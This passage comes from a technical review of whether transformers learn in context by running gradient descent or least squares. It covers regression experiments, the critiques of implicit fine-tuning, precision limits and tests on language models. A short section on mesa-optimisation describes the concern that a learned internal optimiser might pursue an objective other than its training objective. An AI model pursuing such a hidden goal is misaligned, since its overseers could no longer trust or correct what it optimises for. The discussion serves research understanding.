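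This explains why training doesn't prevent the failure. But a model that ran least squares would handle new directions anyway, because the same steps would work there. So even if this reply is correct, the model lacks the generality of least squares.

The failure might come from the first layer, while the later layers carry out a sound procedure. In plain gradient descent, every update to the linear map that the first layer applies to the inputs is a combination of training tokens, so directions that no token contains keep their random starting values. (Hill and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which can change those values, but the right change would not lower the training loss.) Least squares gives the same predictions after any invertible linear map of the inputs, so if the later layers computed it exactly, the random values alone need not make it fail. But those values could change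 the scale of the inputs and the correlations between them, and these transformers perform badly when the scale changes.

A stronger reply is that even the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution would ignore the missing directions, but whether this is true depends on what the researchers restricted. When they restricted the inputs, the weight vectors still varied in every direction, so applying Bayes' rule with that prior gives ordinary least squares, which handles the new inputs.

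The reply does hold for a second experiment, in which Hill and colleagues confined the training weight vectors to a 10-dimensional subspace and let the inputs vary freely. The results were almost the same as before, with large errors on weight vectors from the orthogonal subspace. Here the Bayes-optimal predictor fails too. With negligible noise, it amounts to least squares on the 10 coordinates of each input that lie in the training subspace. If the true w is orthogonal to that subspace, the outputs are unrelated to those coordinates and act as noise with variance ‖w‖². By the random-design formula, fitting this noise with 40 examples adds an error of 10/(40 − 10 − 1) = 0.34 times ‖w‖², so the total is 1.34 times the error from always predicting 0.

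Other measurements fit this account. The weight vectors implied by the model's predictions had an average length of 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. The researchers also trained models on weight vectors from 5- and 15-dimensional subspaces. On tasks like those in training, the error levelled off after about as many examples as the subspace had dimensions, so the 5-dimensional model needed only about 5 examples where least squares needs 20. These models had learned something better suited to their training tasks than least squares, but they failed on other tasks. This fits the experiments by Goddard and colleagues, whose models generalised to the whole sphere only when the training tasks were spread widely over it.

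Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained transformers on 10-dimensional standard normal inputs, then tested them with the mean of every coordinate shifted from 0 to 2 or to 4. The transformers got worse with the smaller shift and showed no useful in-context learning with the larger one. Bayes-optimality cannot explain these failures, because a normal distribution gives every region some probability, so the Bayes-optimal predictor is still least squares on the shifted inputs.

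But training would almost never have produced such prompts. A typical training input has a length of about 3.2, while an input with the larger shift has a length of about 13. A model can be nearly optimal on average and still be wrong on these prompts, because they contribute almost nothing to its average loss. The shift also makes the problem harder for iterative methods, since the inputs now vary about 160 times as much around zero in one direction as in the others. The transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on similarly uneven inputs handled them well, which suggests that the failure comes from the training data rather than a limit of the architecture.

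### A pattern in the activations

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of failure inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the vectors from which the model makes its predictions, one per input, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these vectors are largest. On prompts from the training subspace, two directions dominated and were almost the same for every prompt. On other prompts, the vectors were spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

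To turn this into a test, the researchers measured how closely each prompt's two main directions matched the usual ones, and drew a region that should contain 95% of prompts from the training distribution. It contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace and 19% of those from the orthogonal subspace. For a transformer trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%, as expected, since its training covered both subspaces.

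Prompts that matched the usual directions more closely also had lower errors. This correlation covers familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so some of it may only reflect the difference between the two groups. The pattern could help detect unfamiliar prompts, but it does not identify the step that goes wrong. In a preliminary test on text, the language model Qwen3-4B decoded 43% of words in a common letter-substitution cipher and 10% in a rarer one. Its internal directions were also less consistent for the rarer cipher.

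### A limit on precision

A model can also do worse than an algorithm on the kind of prompt it was trained on. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on noise-free problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. X was always the same size, but its entries were new in each problem, so the models could not store a fixed inverse.

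As the researchers added layers, the error at first fell faster with each layer than it does with each step of gradient descent, which Fu and colleagues had also found. The improvement then stopped, and models with 32 and 64 layers were almost equally accurate, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸. The precision of the arithmetic allows errors as small as about 10⁻¹⁴, which gradient descent reaches if it runs for long enough.

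Whether this gap matters depends on the purpose. If the outputs had noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, least squares would have an expected error of 0.0036 on these problems, more than 300,000 times the transformer's shortfall, so a statistician could treat the two methods as equivalent. The gap would matter to an engineer who solves a long chain of equations in a fluid simulation, because small errors accumulate. The plateau is also evidence that the network does not run one accurate step of a convergent algorithm per layer, because extra layers would then keep reducing the error until it reached the limit of numerical precision.

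Liu and colleagues tested how well a 12-layer transformer generalizes by making the true weights, and therefore the outputs, ten times larger while keeping the distribution of X the same. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. If its errors had grown in proportion to the outputs, its squared error would have risen by a factor of only 100, so its squared error relative to the squared outputs rose by a factor of a million.

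### Why softmax attention multiplies badly

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to multiplication. They break gradient descent and Newton's method into three operations: copying numbers between tokens, applying linear maps, and multiplying numbers together. Two-layer transformers learned the first two with an error of about 10⁻⁸. Even with eight layers, the error on multiplication fell only to 10⁻⁶, and wider layers or more heads helped little.

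They also prove that a single softmax attention head cannot compute the exact square of every input, and so cannot multiply exactly either. The head outputs a weighted average of linear functions of the tokens, which grows at most linearly with the tokens, so a square outgrows it when the inputs are large. The theorem doesn't rule out a good approximation over a limited range, and it covers only one layer.

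The two-headed layer that He and colleagues found shows what such an approximation is like. Apart from the softmax denominators, its positive and negative heads replace a dot product s with

(exp(ωs) − exp(−ωs)) / 2ω.

With ω = 0.13, about the value reached in training, s = 1 becomes 1.003, but s = 10 becomes 13.1. The layer multiplies almost correctly on numbers of the usual size and badly on larger ones. A smaller ω would extend the range, but the result would then be the difference between two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. A network could therefore follow the steps of gradient descent approximately and still have both of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues report, so their results rule out only an exact numerical algorithm.

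### Architectures that can multiply

Linear attention and BaseConv avoid this limitation because they consist of sums and products. BaseConv is an architecture that multiplies each entry by a weighted sum of entries from other positions. BaseConv networks with up to 100 layers and parameters set by hand carried out gradient descent with an error of about 10⁻¹³.

But when Liu and colleagues trained BaseConv directly on least-squares problems, it was no more accurate than a transformer, and the largest models were 100 times worse. Training did not find the algorithm, even though BaseConv can express it. They then simplified the task by giving the model a problem and a current guess and having it output only the gradient. They also changed the training procedure to reduce random variation between batches of data, which had been hiding the small corrections needed for high precision. Three-layer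 BaseConv and linear attention models then learned the gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³.

Each of these models performs one step of the algorithm. When the researchers' program applied a model repeatedly, updating the guess each time, the final error was about 10⁻¹². They also trained models to perform up to four steps at once, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. They could not train deeper models stably without layer normalisation, but adding it made small models over 1,000 times less accurate.

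On larger outputs, BaseConv lost far less accuracy than the transformer. Linear attention lost about as much as the transformer, and its repeated steps diverged when the weights were more than four times their usual size. Linear attention can express the gradient exactly, and in training this model had matched it almost to the limit of numerical precision. So even when an architecture can express an algorithm exactly, a model that matches the algorithm almost perfectly on its training distribution may not do so on other inputs.

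### Ceilings on predictions

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) studied functions with a single input, f(x) = ax + b. They trained more than 30 transformers, with 1 to 18 layers, and found that each model's predictions stayed within an upper and a lower limit.

Some of these models were trained with a, b and x between −5 and 5, so the largest possible output in training was 5·5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of f(x) = 9x, the largest of these models made accurate predictions up to about 30, but its predictions then stayed near 30 as x increased. When the outputs in the prompt were far outside the training range, the predictions became erratic.

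The next table shows the mean squared error of a 12-layer model trained with a, b and x all standard normal. Only the spread of a and b changes at test time. Least squares has an error of zero at every spread.

| Standard deviation of a and b | Transformer | Average of three nearest examples | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.2 |
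| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.3 |

On the largest functions, the transformer did far worse than averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples, a crude method that needs no training. Its errors also followed a different pattern, which suggests that the transformer does not itself average nearby examples.

The models trained by Naim and colleagues predict well on functions from the training distribution, but the researchers argue that the models do not work out the coefficients a and b from the examples. They propose instead that attention layers store many input-output relations from training, and that the model finds stored relations close to the prompt and adjusts them until they fit the examples. Under this proposal, predictions stay within the range of the stored outputs, and more layers help because they store more relations. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully shown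 that transformers work this way.

The proposal is more plausible for their tasks than for tasks with more dimensions. A function with two coefficients is always close to some function from training, but Garg and colleagues had already ruled out stored weight vectors as an explanation in 20 dimensions.

The ceiling may also have a simpler cause. GPT-2-type models apply layer normalisation just before the final linear map. This gives the last vector a nearly fixed length, which limits the size of the output whatever algorithm the earlier layers run. Training only has to make this limit large enough to cover the training outputs, so a model that found a and b correctly could still be unable to output 9x for a large x. The ceiling therefore shows a lack of generality, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses.

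### Does wider training solve the problem?

Training on broader data often reduces these failures, as expected if they come from narrow training data. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs at one, two and three times the usual scale, and its errors on rescaled inputs grew much less than those of a model trained at a single scale.

Naim and colleagues also trained models on larger numbers, which extended their range. Models trained with a standard deviation of 10 handled large values better than models trained with a standard deviation of 1, but were less accurate on small ones. With a standard deviation of 100, the models performed poorly on all the smaller values in the tests. The researchers call this a dilemma between precision and generality. They tested only small models with a fixed amount of training, so larger models or longer training might weaken the trade-off. For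 a single linear attention layer, though, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training on varied covariances leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

Training on a wider range of data extends the range over which a model works. The range of least squares is limited only by the computer's arithmetic. Success after wider training therefore shows that transformers can learn to cover more cases, not that they have learned the general method.

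### Unusual coefficients and noise

Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* that transformers can be more robust than classical methods. They varied the distributions of the weights, the inputs and the noise, and compared 12-layer transformers with least squares, ridge regression and a method that minimises the sum of absolute errors.

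The transformer beat all the classical methods with up to about 30 examples when the coefficients came from an exponential distribution, which is never negative. It only matched them when the coefficient vectors were spread evenly over a sphere. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model infers the distribution of the coefficients from the prompt. A model trained on such tasks could instead store the distribution in its parameters. Exponential coefficients with mean 1 also have variance 1, so before seeing any examples, guessing 1 for each coefficient gives half the expected squared error of guessing 0, which is where least squares and ridge regression start.

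The transformer also matched or beat the classical methods under five kinds of non-normal noise. One was Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance and produces extreme outliers. With this noise, least squares and ridge regression did not improve with more examples, while the transformer did, and by more than the method based on absolute errors. The comparison did not include an optimal method, so it doesn't show how close the transformer came to the best possible result.

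The other four kinds of noise are never negative, which favours the transformer. Such noise raises every output by a constant on average. A trained model can learn to add that constant, but the classical methods in the comparison can't account for it because they fit no intercept. The transformer's advantage was clearest for gamma noise, which also had the largest average, 2. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the baseline for exponential noise is also not optimal, because it ignores the fact that the noise cannot be negative.

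With skewed inputs, and with inputs that depended on the previous one in the prompt, the transformer matched least squares but did not beat it. The researchers trained and tested each model on the same kind of input, so these results are compatible with those of Hill and colleagues, whose models failed when the inputs changed after training. Transformers can learn a method that suits unusual data better than least squares does. This is evidence against the claim that they always learn least squares, but it gives little indication of how general their methods are.

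### Examples that depend on one another

Real sequences seldom consist of independent examples. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, extended the theory of linear attention to prompts whose inputs are correlated. If K_ij is the correlation between inputs i and j, and the query is independent of the examples, then n correlated examples are worth only

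n_eff = n(1 + σ²)/(k₂ + σ²), with k₂ = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j K_ij²,

independent ones. (Here σ² is the noise variance on a scale where the outputs without noise have variance 1.) The formula holds for large d and n, as long as the correlations do not extend over a growing share of the prompt.

Without noise, the same result follows from the earlier calculation for a single layer, in which each pair of independent examples contributed the identity matrix I. A correlated pair contributes (1 + (d + 1)K_ij²)I, which changes the lowest possible error from (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) to

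(d + 1)/(n/k₂ + d + 1).

Suppose neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.5, inputs two places apart 0.25, and so on. Then k₂ is about 1.67, and 40 examples are equivalent to about 24 uncorrelated ones. Least squares on noise-free data still recovers w exactly, because any 20 linearly independent inputs determine a 20-dimensional w, however correlated they are.

If the query is also correlated with the examples before it, the error falls. In the experiments, the gain was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention. Letey and colleagues attribute the difference to softmax attention's ability to give more weight to the examples most informative about a particular query. Least squares instead fits one weight vector to the whole prompt and uses it for every query.

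## Tests of the gradient-descent account on language models

The transformers in which researchers found gradient descent, or a faster algorithm, were all trained on regression problems. Language models are trained on text, and this training doesn't directly reward them for fitting a function to the prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some set of parameters makes a transformer run gradient descent on its context examples. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this for linear regression by constructing such a layer by hand. The stronger claim, which doesn't follow from the weaker one, is that models pretrained on ordinary text do the same on any well-defined task.

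### Attention to examples as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued for a version of the stronger claim. They start from an ordinary network layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. Gradient descent changes the matrix by a sum of products, one for each training example:

ΔW = Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ,

where x_i is the layer's input for example i, and e_i is the error signal at its output multiplied by the negative learning rate. After training, the layer computes

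(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σ_i e_i (x_i·x).

The sum on the right has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values, the old inputs as keys and the new input as the query.

Dai and colleagues then run the argument backwards. They take an attention head in a language model, drop the softmax and the scaling, and separate the tokens of the context examples from the tokens of the query text. If q is the query vector of the last token, the head's output is

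(W_zero + ΔW_ICL) q, with W_zero = Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ and ΔW_ICL = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ,

where j runs over the query text and i over the examples. W_zero alone gives the head's output for a prompt without examples. Adding examples therefore has the same effect on the head as adding ΔW_ICL to a matrix of parameters. Dai and colleagues call the value vectors v_i "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

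The algebra is correct for linear attention, and Katharopoulos and colleagues used the same regrouping to make attention faster. But a gradient has to be the gradient of some function. In the trained layer, e_i depends on the correct answer and on a loss, while in the attention head, v_i is the token's vector multiplied by W_V, whatever W_V is. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* asks which function the meta-gradients are gradients of, and Dai and colleagues don't name one. Von Oswald and colleagues use a squared loss, and the values in their construction are its errors.

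### Comparison with real fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also looked for similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning in practice. They used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification datasets. Each prompt had up to 32 examples. They fine-tuned the same models on the same examples in the same order, taking one step per example and updating only the matrices that produce keys and values.

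| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt examples also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention scores within the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

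The two similarities are cosines, which equal 1 when two vectors point the same way.

The figures in the first row are high partly because the examples corrected so many answers, whether or not fine-tuning also corrected them. On one film-review dataset, the smaller model with examples was right on 92.7% of all reviews, and on 91.8% of those where fine-tuning had corrected the answer. On a harder dataset with five labels, the figures were 45% and 67%. That is more overlap than the model's overall accuracy would predict, but both methods may simply have corrected the easier cases. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model also scored higher with examples in the prompt (76%) than after fine-tuning (64%), compared with 55% with neither.

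Random changes are a weak baseline for the other measures because, as the forum post points out, two changes that both improve a model at a task will probably resemble each other more than either resembles noise, whatever the mechanism. The highest similarity of attention scores on any dataset was 0.687, and on that dataset it was also 0.687 before fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues also tested an attention layer based on momentum, an optimisation technique that averages recent gradients. They added a running average of past value vectors to the attention layers of a 350-million-parameter model and trained it from scratch. Its average accuracy on six in-context tasks was 54.7%, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary model. They take this as support for the analogy with gradient descent, but note that the extra term strengthens the influence of recent tokens, which could help a language model for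 other reasons.

### Similarity in untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to the same length before calculating how much it changed. Let z be the output without examples. Suppose that in-context learning adds a random vector r and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′, each with three times the squared length of z. The two changes have nothing in common, so their cosine should be 0. Both new outputs are twice as long as z, however, and after scaling the changes become

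(r − z)/2‖z‖ and (r′ − z)/2‖z‖.

Both now contain −z, and their cosine is 1/4, which is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, removing the scaling lowered the average from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then ran the comparison on untrained networks. On five datasets, the corrected similarity of attention outputs averaged 0.09 for both the pretrained model and a network with random parameters, and 0.12 for a network that kept only the pretrained embeddings and normalisation layers. An untrained network does not learn in context, so a score of this size cannot be evidence of a learned form of gradient descent.

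The results for attention scores were less one-sided. On a corrected version of that measure, the pretrained model averaged 0.22, against 0.15 for the random network and 0.10 for the one with pretrained embeddings. Most of the pretrained model's lead over the random network came from one dataset.

Deutch and colleagues also point out a structural difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads examples in its prompt, the change in a layer's output can depend only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, a layer's gradient also depends on all the layers after it, because the error is passed backwards from the final output. They tested a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer predicts the next token itself and is updated using only the error of that prediction. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention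 scores. These values are still low, and the researchers could not rule out that the variant scored better only because its updates were larger.

None of this counts against the results on regression transformers, which concern a different kind of gradient descent. Dai and colleagues mean descent on the language model's own parameters, which has a very complicated gradient, whereas von Oswald and colleagues mean descent on the few coefficients of a linear function fitted to the prompt, where the gradient is simple.

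### Example order, weights and outputs

Shen and colleagues object to both versions, partly because of the effect of example order. Standard gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas language models are sensitive to it. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can process examples one at a time, as it did in the experiments of Dai and colleagues, and the order then matters. Shen and colleagues had already tested this case. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles with topic labels in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more than those of models fine-tuned with two optimisers that take examples in sequence. This result counts against the fine-tuning procedures they tried, but it is not conclusive, because the sensitivity of such an optimiser to order depends on its step size.

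Another argument is that the parameters in the hand-built layer are very different from those of a real model. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence, because if we rotate the token vectors and adjust the matrices to match, the layer carries out the same gradient step with hardly any zeros. Shen and colleagues also note that the factor η/n in the construction depends on the number of examples and becomes infinite when there are none. Softmax attention mostly avoids this problem.

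They also followed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, through part of its pretraining. Its accuracy with news examples stayed about the same while its parameters kept changing. They conclude that in-context learning does not depend on one special set of parameters, so a proof for one set is not enough. But many sets of parameters can carry out the same algorithm, so the finding is compatible with gradient descent.

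Their most direct test compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples for 200 passes, changing either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, where a small internal model might be. They then compared the ten most probable tokens from each version. When the original model was prompted with the same examples in different orders, its predictions shared more of these tokens with each other than with the predictions of any fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning was also much less accurate than in-context learning. With eight examples it classified 42% of news articles correctly, and it needed 512 to reach 69%.

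But most pairs of fine-tuned versions, trained with different learning rates or numbers of passes, also had few top tokens in common, so by this standard most gradient-descent runs would not be equivalent to each other either. Two hundred passes over eight examples can also distort a model in ways that one small step would not. Shen and colleagues have shown that in-context learning differs from these fine-tuning runs, but they acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for an internal model, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

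### An exact identity and its limits

The account of Dai and colleagues is only approximate for real attention, because it drops the softmax. The result of Dherin and colleagues is exact. Let a be the output of an attention layer for the query without the examples, and a + δ its output with them. The next layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W. To get the same result without the examples, we need a change ΔW such that

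(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ).

As long as a is not zero, the smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

It has rank one, which means that it is the product of one column and one row.

For example, let W be the single row (3, 1) and let a = (1, 0). If the examples change the attention output to (1, 1), the product with W rises from 3 to 4. The formula gives ΔW = (1, 0), and the new row, (4, 1), gives 4 when multiplied by the old output (1, 0). Suppose that for another query, the same examples change the output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The product should again become 4, and the formula now gives ΔW = (0, 3). The change from the first query would give 1 instead. In general, then, a prompt corresponds to a different weight change for each query, whereas fine-tuning produces one new set of weights for all queries.

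The identity also holds for every prompt and for any parameters, including the random ones of an untrained network. It even holds for recurrent networks, which have no attention. This generality makes it mathematically useful but poor evidence about learning.

Dherin and colleagues go on to write the changes caused by successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. Any sequence of additions can take this form. If a matrix changes from W_i to W_i + G_i, the change is a gradient step of size h on the loss

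L_i(W) = −trace(G_iᵀW)/h.

This loss is linear in W, so it has no minimum for the steps to approach, and a new loss replaces it at the next token. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows from algebra alone. In their view, the substance of the result is that G_i measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

They show that for specially chosen linear attention parameters, the changes add up to one gradient-descent step on the squared error of the context examples, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. In experiments on small transformers trained on linear regression, the implicit changes and those from ordinary fine-tuning reduced the test error in similar ways as the prompt grew, and they pointed in similar directions. With attention, the additional change from each new example shrank towards zero, while in a recurrent network it stayed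 erratic. A single fixed change, fitted to as many as 100 queries, also worked approximately for new queries. These experiments test more than the identity, but the models were trained on regression, so the account remains untested on language models.

### Mesa-optimisation

A network that ran gradient descent on its prompt would be an example of mesa-optimisation, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call the training algorithm, which searches for parameters with a low loss, the base optimiser. The network it produces is a mesa-optimiser if it runs an optimisation algorithm of its own. They worried that such a network might optimise for something other than the training objective, and that safety properties of the base optimiser might not carry over to it.

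In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues adopted the term "mesa-optimisation" to distinguish optimisation that arises inside the network as a by-product from the optimisation that researchers set up and control. They hypothesise that training on next-token prediction leads a transformer to build a linear model of the current sequence and to improve it with gradient information as tokens arrive. Their training task is closer to that of language models because the network predicts each next element instead of answering a query at the end of a list of pairs. The data are still far from text. Deutch and colleagues describe each element of a sequence as a matrix times the previous element, plus noise. The algorithm found in the trained models combines gradient descent with preconditioning.

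An engineer who had hoped to find a mesa-optimiser in a real language model wrote the forum post. The engineer credits von Oswald and colleagues with showing that a single linear attention layer trained on regression learns to perform a gradient step, but objects that the match gets worse for softmax attention and that deeper models match only GD++, a variant with extra adjustable parameters. Another objection is that text prompts, unlike regression prompts, are ambiguous. "What is the capital of Germany?" could precede "Berlin", another quiz question or a complaint about geography. GPT has already learned the capital, and the examples in the prompt show that the user wants a correct answer. It is unclear what function the model would fit by gradient descent here, or how it would turn the words into a regression problem.

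The objection about GD++ has a reasonable answer. Tuning only two numbers was enough to match the two-layer model. The change GD++ makes to the inputs can only help a later layer, which would explain why it appears in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, a difference the post calls odd. A linear transformer layer multiplies the examples' outputs by their inputs and by the query, so the post is wrong to describe it as equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. That equivalence would make the match almost inevitable, but training still has to find the right matrices.

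The objection about text is harder to answer. It is consistent with the evidence that examples often help a model recognise a task it already knows. The objection is weaker when the prompt contains a mapping the model cannot have encountered before, but no one in this dispute has identified what loss a language model would then be minimising.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimisers because these algorithms search a space of possible parameters. One gradient step is a very short search, and a network that calculates the least-squares solution by division, like the ones Hagiwara constructed, does not search at all, although its answers may be better. In the regression models, the internal objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt. Finding the same process in a language model would confirm that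 mesa-optimisation occurs, but not that the model has a goal lasting beyond the prompt.

### Regression problems written as text

Language models can also attempt regression directly, with the numbers written out as text. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave regression problems in this form to 12 models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each example listed its features and its output on separate lines, with inputs rounded to two decimal places. The researchers told the models to reply with only a number, so that they could not write out a calculation. They compared the models' predictions with those of standard statistical methods at default settings and simple rules such as predicting the average output.

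The linear tasks had one to three input variables, some of which did not affect the output. Coefficients came from the range 0 to 100, and each prompt had 50 examples. With one relevant variable out of three, the average absolute errors over 100 tasks were:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

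For comparison, always predicting the average output would give an error of about 40. Rounding the inputs can explain most of linear regression's error, because an average coefficient of 50 times an average rounding error of 0.0025 is 0.125. Claude 3 Opus was therefore close to the best possible result. It ranked third of 31 methods, behind linear regression and a version of it with polynomial terms. Both models' lead over gradient boosting and random forests is less impressive, because those methods combine many step functions, which fit straight lines poorly.

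The models also did well on curved functions. On one of the statistician Jerome Friedman's three standard test functions, Claude 3 Opus beat every other method except linear regression with polynomial terms. The pretraining data might have included examples from these functions, so Vacareanu and colleagues invented new functions. On one of these, a rising line with two added waves, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The language models did poorly on functions computed by random neural networks, though they generally still beat the simple rules. GPT-4 kept improving as the number of examples grew from 20 to 500.

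### Retrieving knowledge and learning from numbers

In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) consider that study's precautions against familiar data insufficient. They tried to measure how much prior knowledge contributes instead of removing it. They used three real datasets: used-car prices, American medical insurance costs and Indian students' chances of getting into graduate school. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B one to three features per case and 10, 30 or 100 examples.

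Some prompts named the features, such as mileage and fuel economy. Others called them "Feature 1" and "Feature 2", which left the model only the numbers. A third kind kept the real names but replaced the example outputs with random numbers. A fourth kind requested estimates without any examples, giving only the mean and standard deviation of the outputs.

Prompts with anonymous features gave better predictions than either the estimates without examples or the average output, so the models did learn from the numbers. Real names improved the predictions further. Unrelated names, such as "Married" in place of smoker status, gave the same results as anonymous ones. Random outputs gave the worst predictions, and adding more of them made the predictions worse still. In classification, by contrast, Min and colleagues found that random labels had only a small effect.

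Nafar and colleagues conclude that in-context learning lies on a spectrum between retrieval and learning. More examples in the prompt move a model towards learning, while informative variable names move it towards retrieval. An accurate prediction of a car's price is therefore poor evidence that the model is running a regression algorithm, because it may have retrieved the approximate price of a car with that mileage from its training data.

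### Newer tests

In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 on a numerical problem with many more dimensions. Each task had two clusters of points, centred on a random vector μ and on −μ, and the model had to decide which cluster a new point belonged to. The researchers wrote each point as a list of 50 to 200 numbers and gave the model 5 to 40 labelled points.

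When μ had a length of 0.3, Gemini's accuracy was near chance, which is not surprising because even someone who knew μ would be right only 62% of the time. When μ had a length of 6.45 and 100 dimensions, Gemini classified 70% to 90% of new points correctly, depending on the number of examples.

One step of gradient descent would have done much better, classifying more than 99% of points correctly on these tasks with five examples. If the labels are +1 and −1, a step from zero weights adds up the products y_i x_i, and the sign of that sum's dot product with the new point gives the point's cluster. Gemini therefore did not carry out even one accurate gradient step on these prompts. It may have had trouble reading long lists of decimals, a problem regression transformers don't have.

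In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers on language models and structured data, Rezaee (2026) argues that a language model can match the accuracy of a specialised method without performing the same computation. In one of the reviewed papers, Fatemi and colleagues gave the same model different text descriptions of the same graphs, and accuracy varied by 5 to 62 percentage points depending on the task. In another, Bordt and colleagues found that some apparently strong results on tables with few examples could not be distinguished from memorisation of the test data.

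### What accurate predictions can reveal

The results on linear functions still rule out some explanations. The coefficients were new in every task, so Claude 3 Opus could not have memorised the answers. Its error was 0.14, whereas averaging earlier outputs would have left an error of about 40. The best single gradient step from zero would have left an average absolute error of about 10, based on the formula for one attention layer, in which 4/54 of the squared error remains with 50 examples in three dimensions.

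Many other methods remain possible. Least squares, a long run of gradient descent and Newton's method all give the same answer on noise-free data with three inputs. So does solving for the coefficients from any three suitable examples and ignoring the other 47. Noise would help distinguish these methods. If the noise had variance 1, least squares on all 50 examples would have an expected squared error of 3/46, or about 0.07, while a solution from three examples would usually be much less accurate. Prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, or with strongly correlated inputs, would distinguish other candidates if researchers compared the predictions themselves and not only the size of the errors.

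A model's own explanation does not establish how it reached its answer. When Vacareanu and colleagues let the models explain their predictions, the explanation sometimes did not match the number. Newer systems can also write and run a program. Rezaee treats such cases separately because the program does the calculation, so its accuracy is no evidence of what happens in the model's own layers.

Chandrupatla and colleagues planned a more direct comparison. They would give random linear regression problems to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, and compare its errors with those of one step of gradient descent and of GD++. Their discussion of the results covers only the commercial models.

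## Parts of language models that carry in-context learning

Comparing outputs does not show how a language model uses its examples, so researchers have also looked inside models trained on text for attention heads that in-context learning depends on. They then remove these heads or replace their outputs. Most of this work concerns two kinds of head. Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Heads of the second kind together produce a function vector, an internal activation that makes the model do a task when it is added to the model's activations on a prompt without examples.

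### How an induction head works

Suppose a model reads the five tokens

red 7 blue 4 red

and has to predict the next one. If the pattern repeats, the answer is 7. An induction head finds it with the help of another head in an earlier layer.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that token to the current vector. The vector for "7" now also records that "red" came before it, and the vector for "4" records "blue".
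2. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query vector from the last token, "red". It computes key vectors from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key of "7".
3. The softmax turns this match into attention. If the score for "7" is 4 and the other four scores are 0, "7" receives a weight of 0.93.
4. The head's value vectors carry the identity of each token, so its output makes "7" more probable as the next token.

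The rule works for any two tokens, even if they never appeared together in pretraining. It normally needs two layers, because in the first layer the key for "7" depends only on "7" and not on "red".

### A sudden change in training

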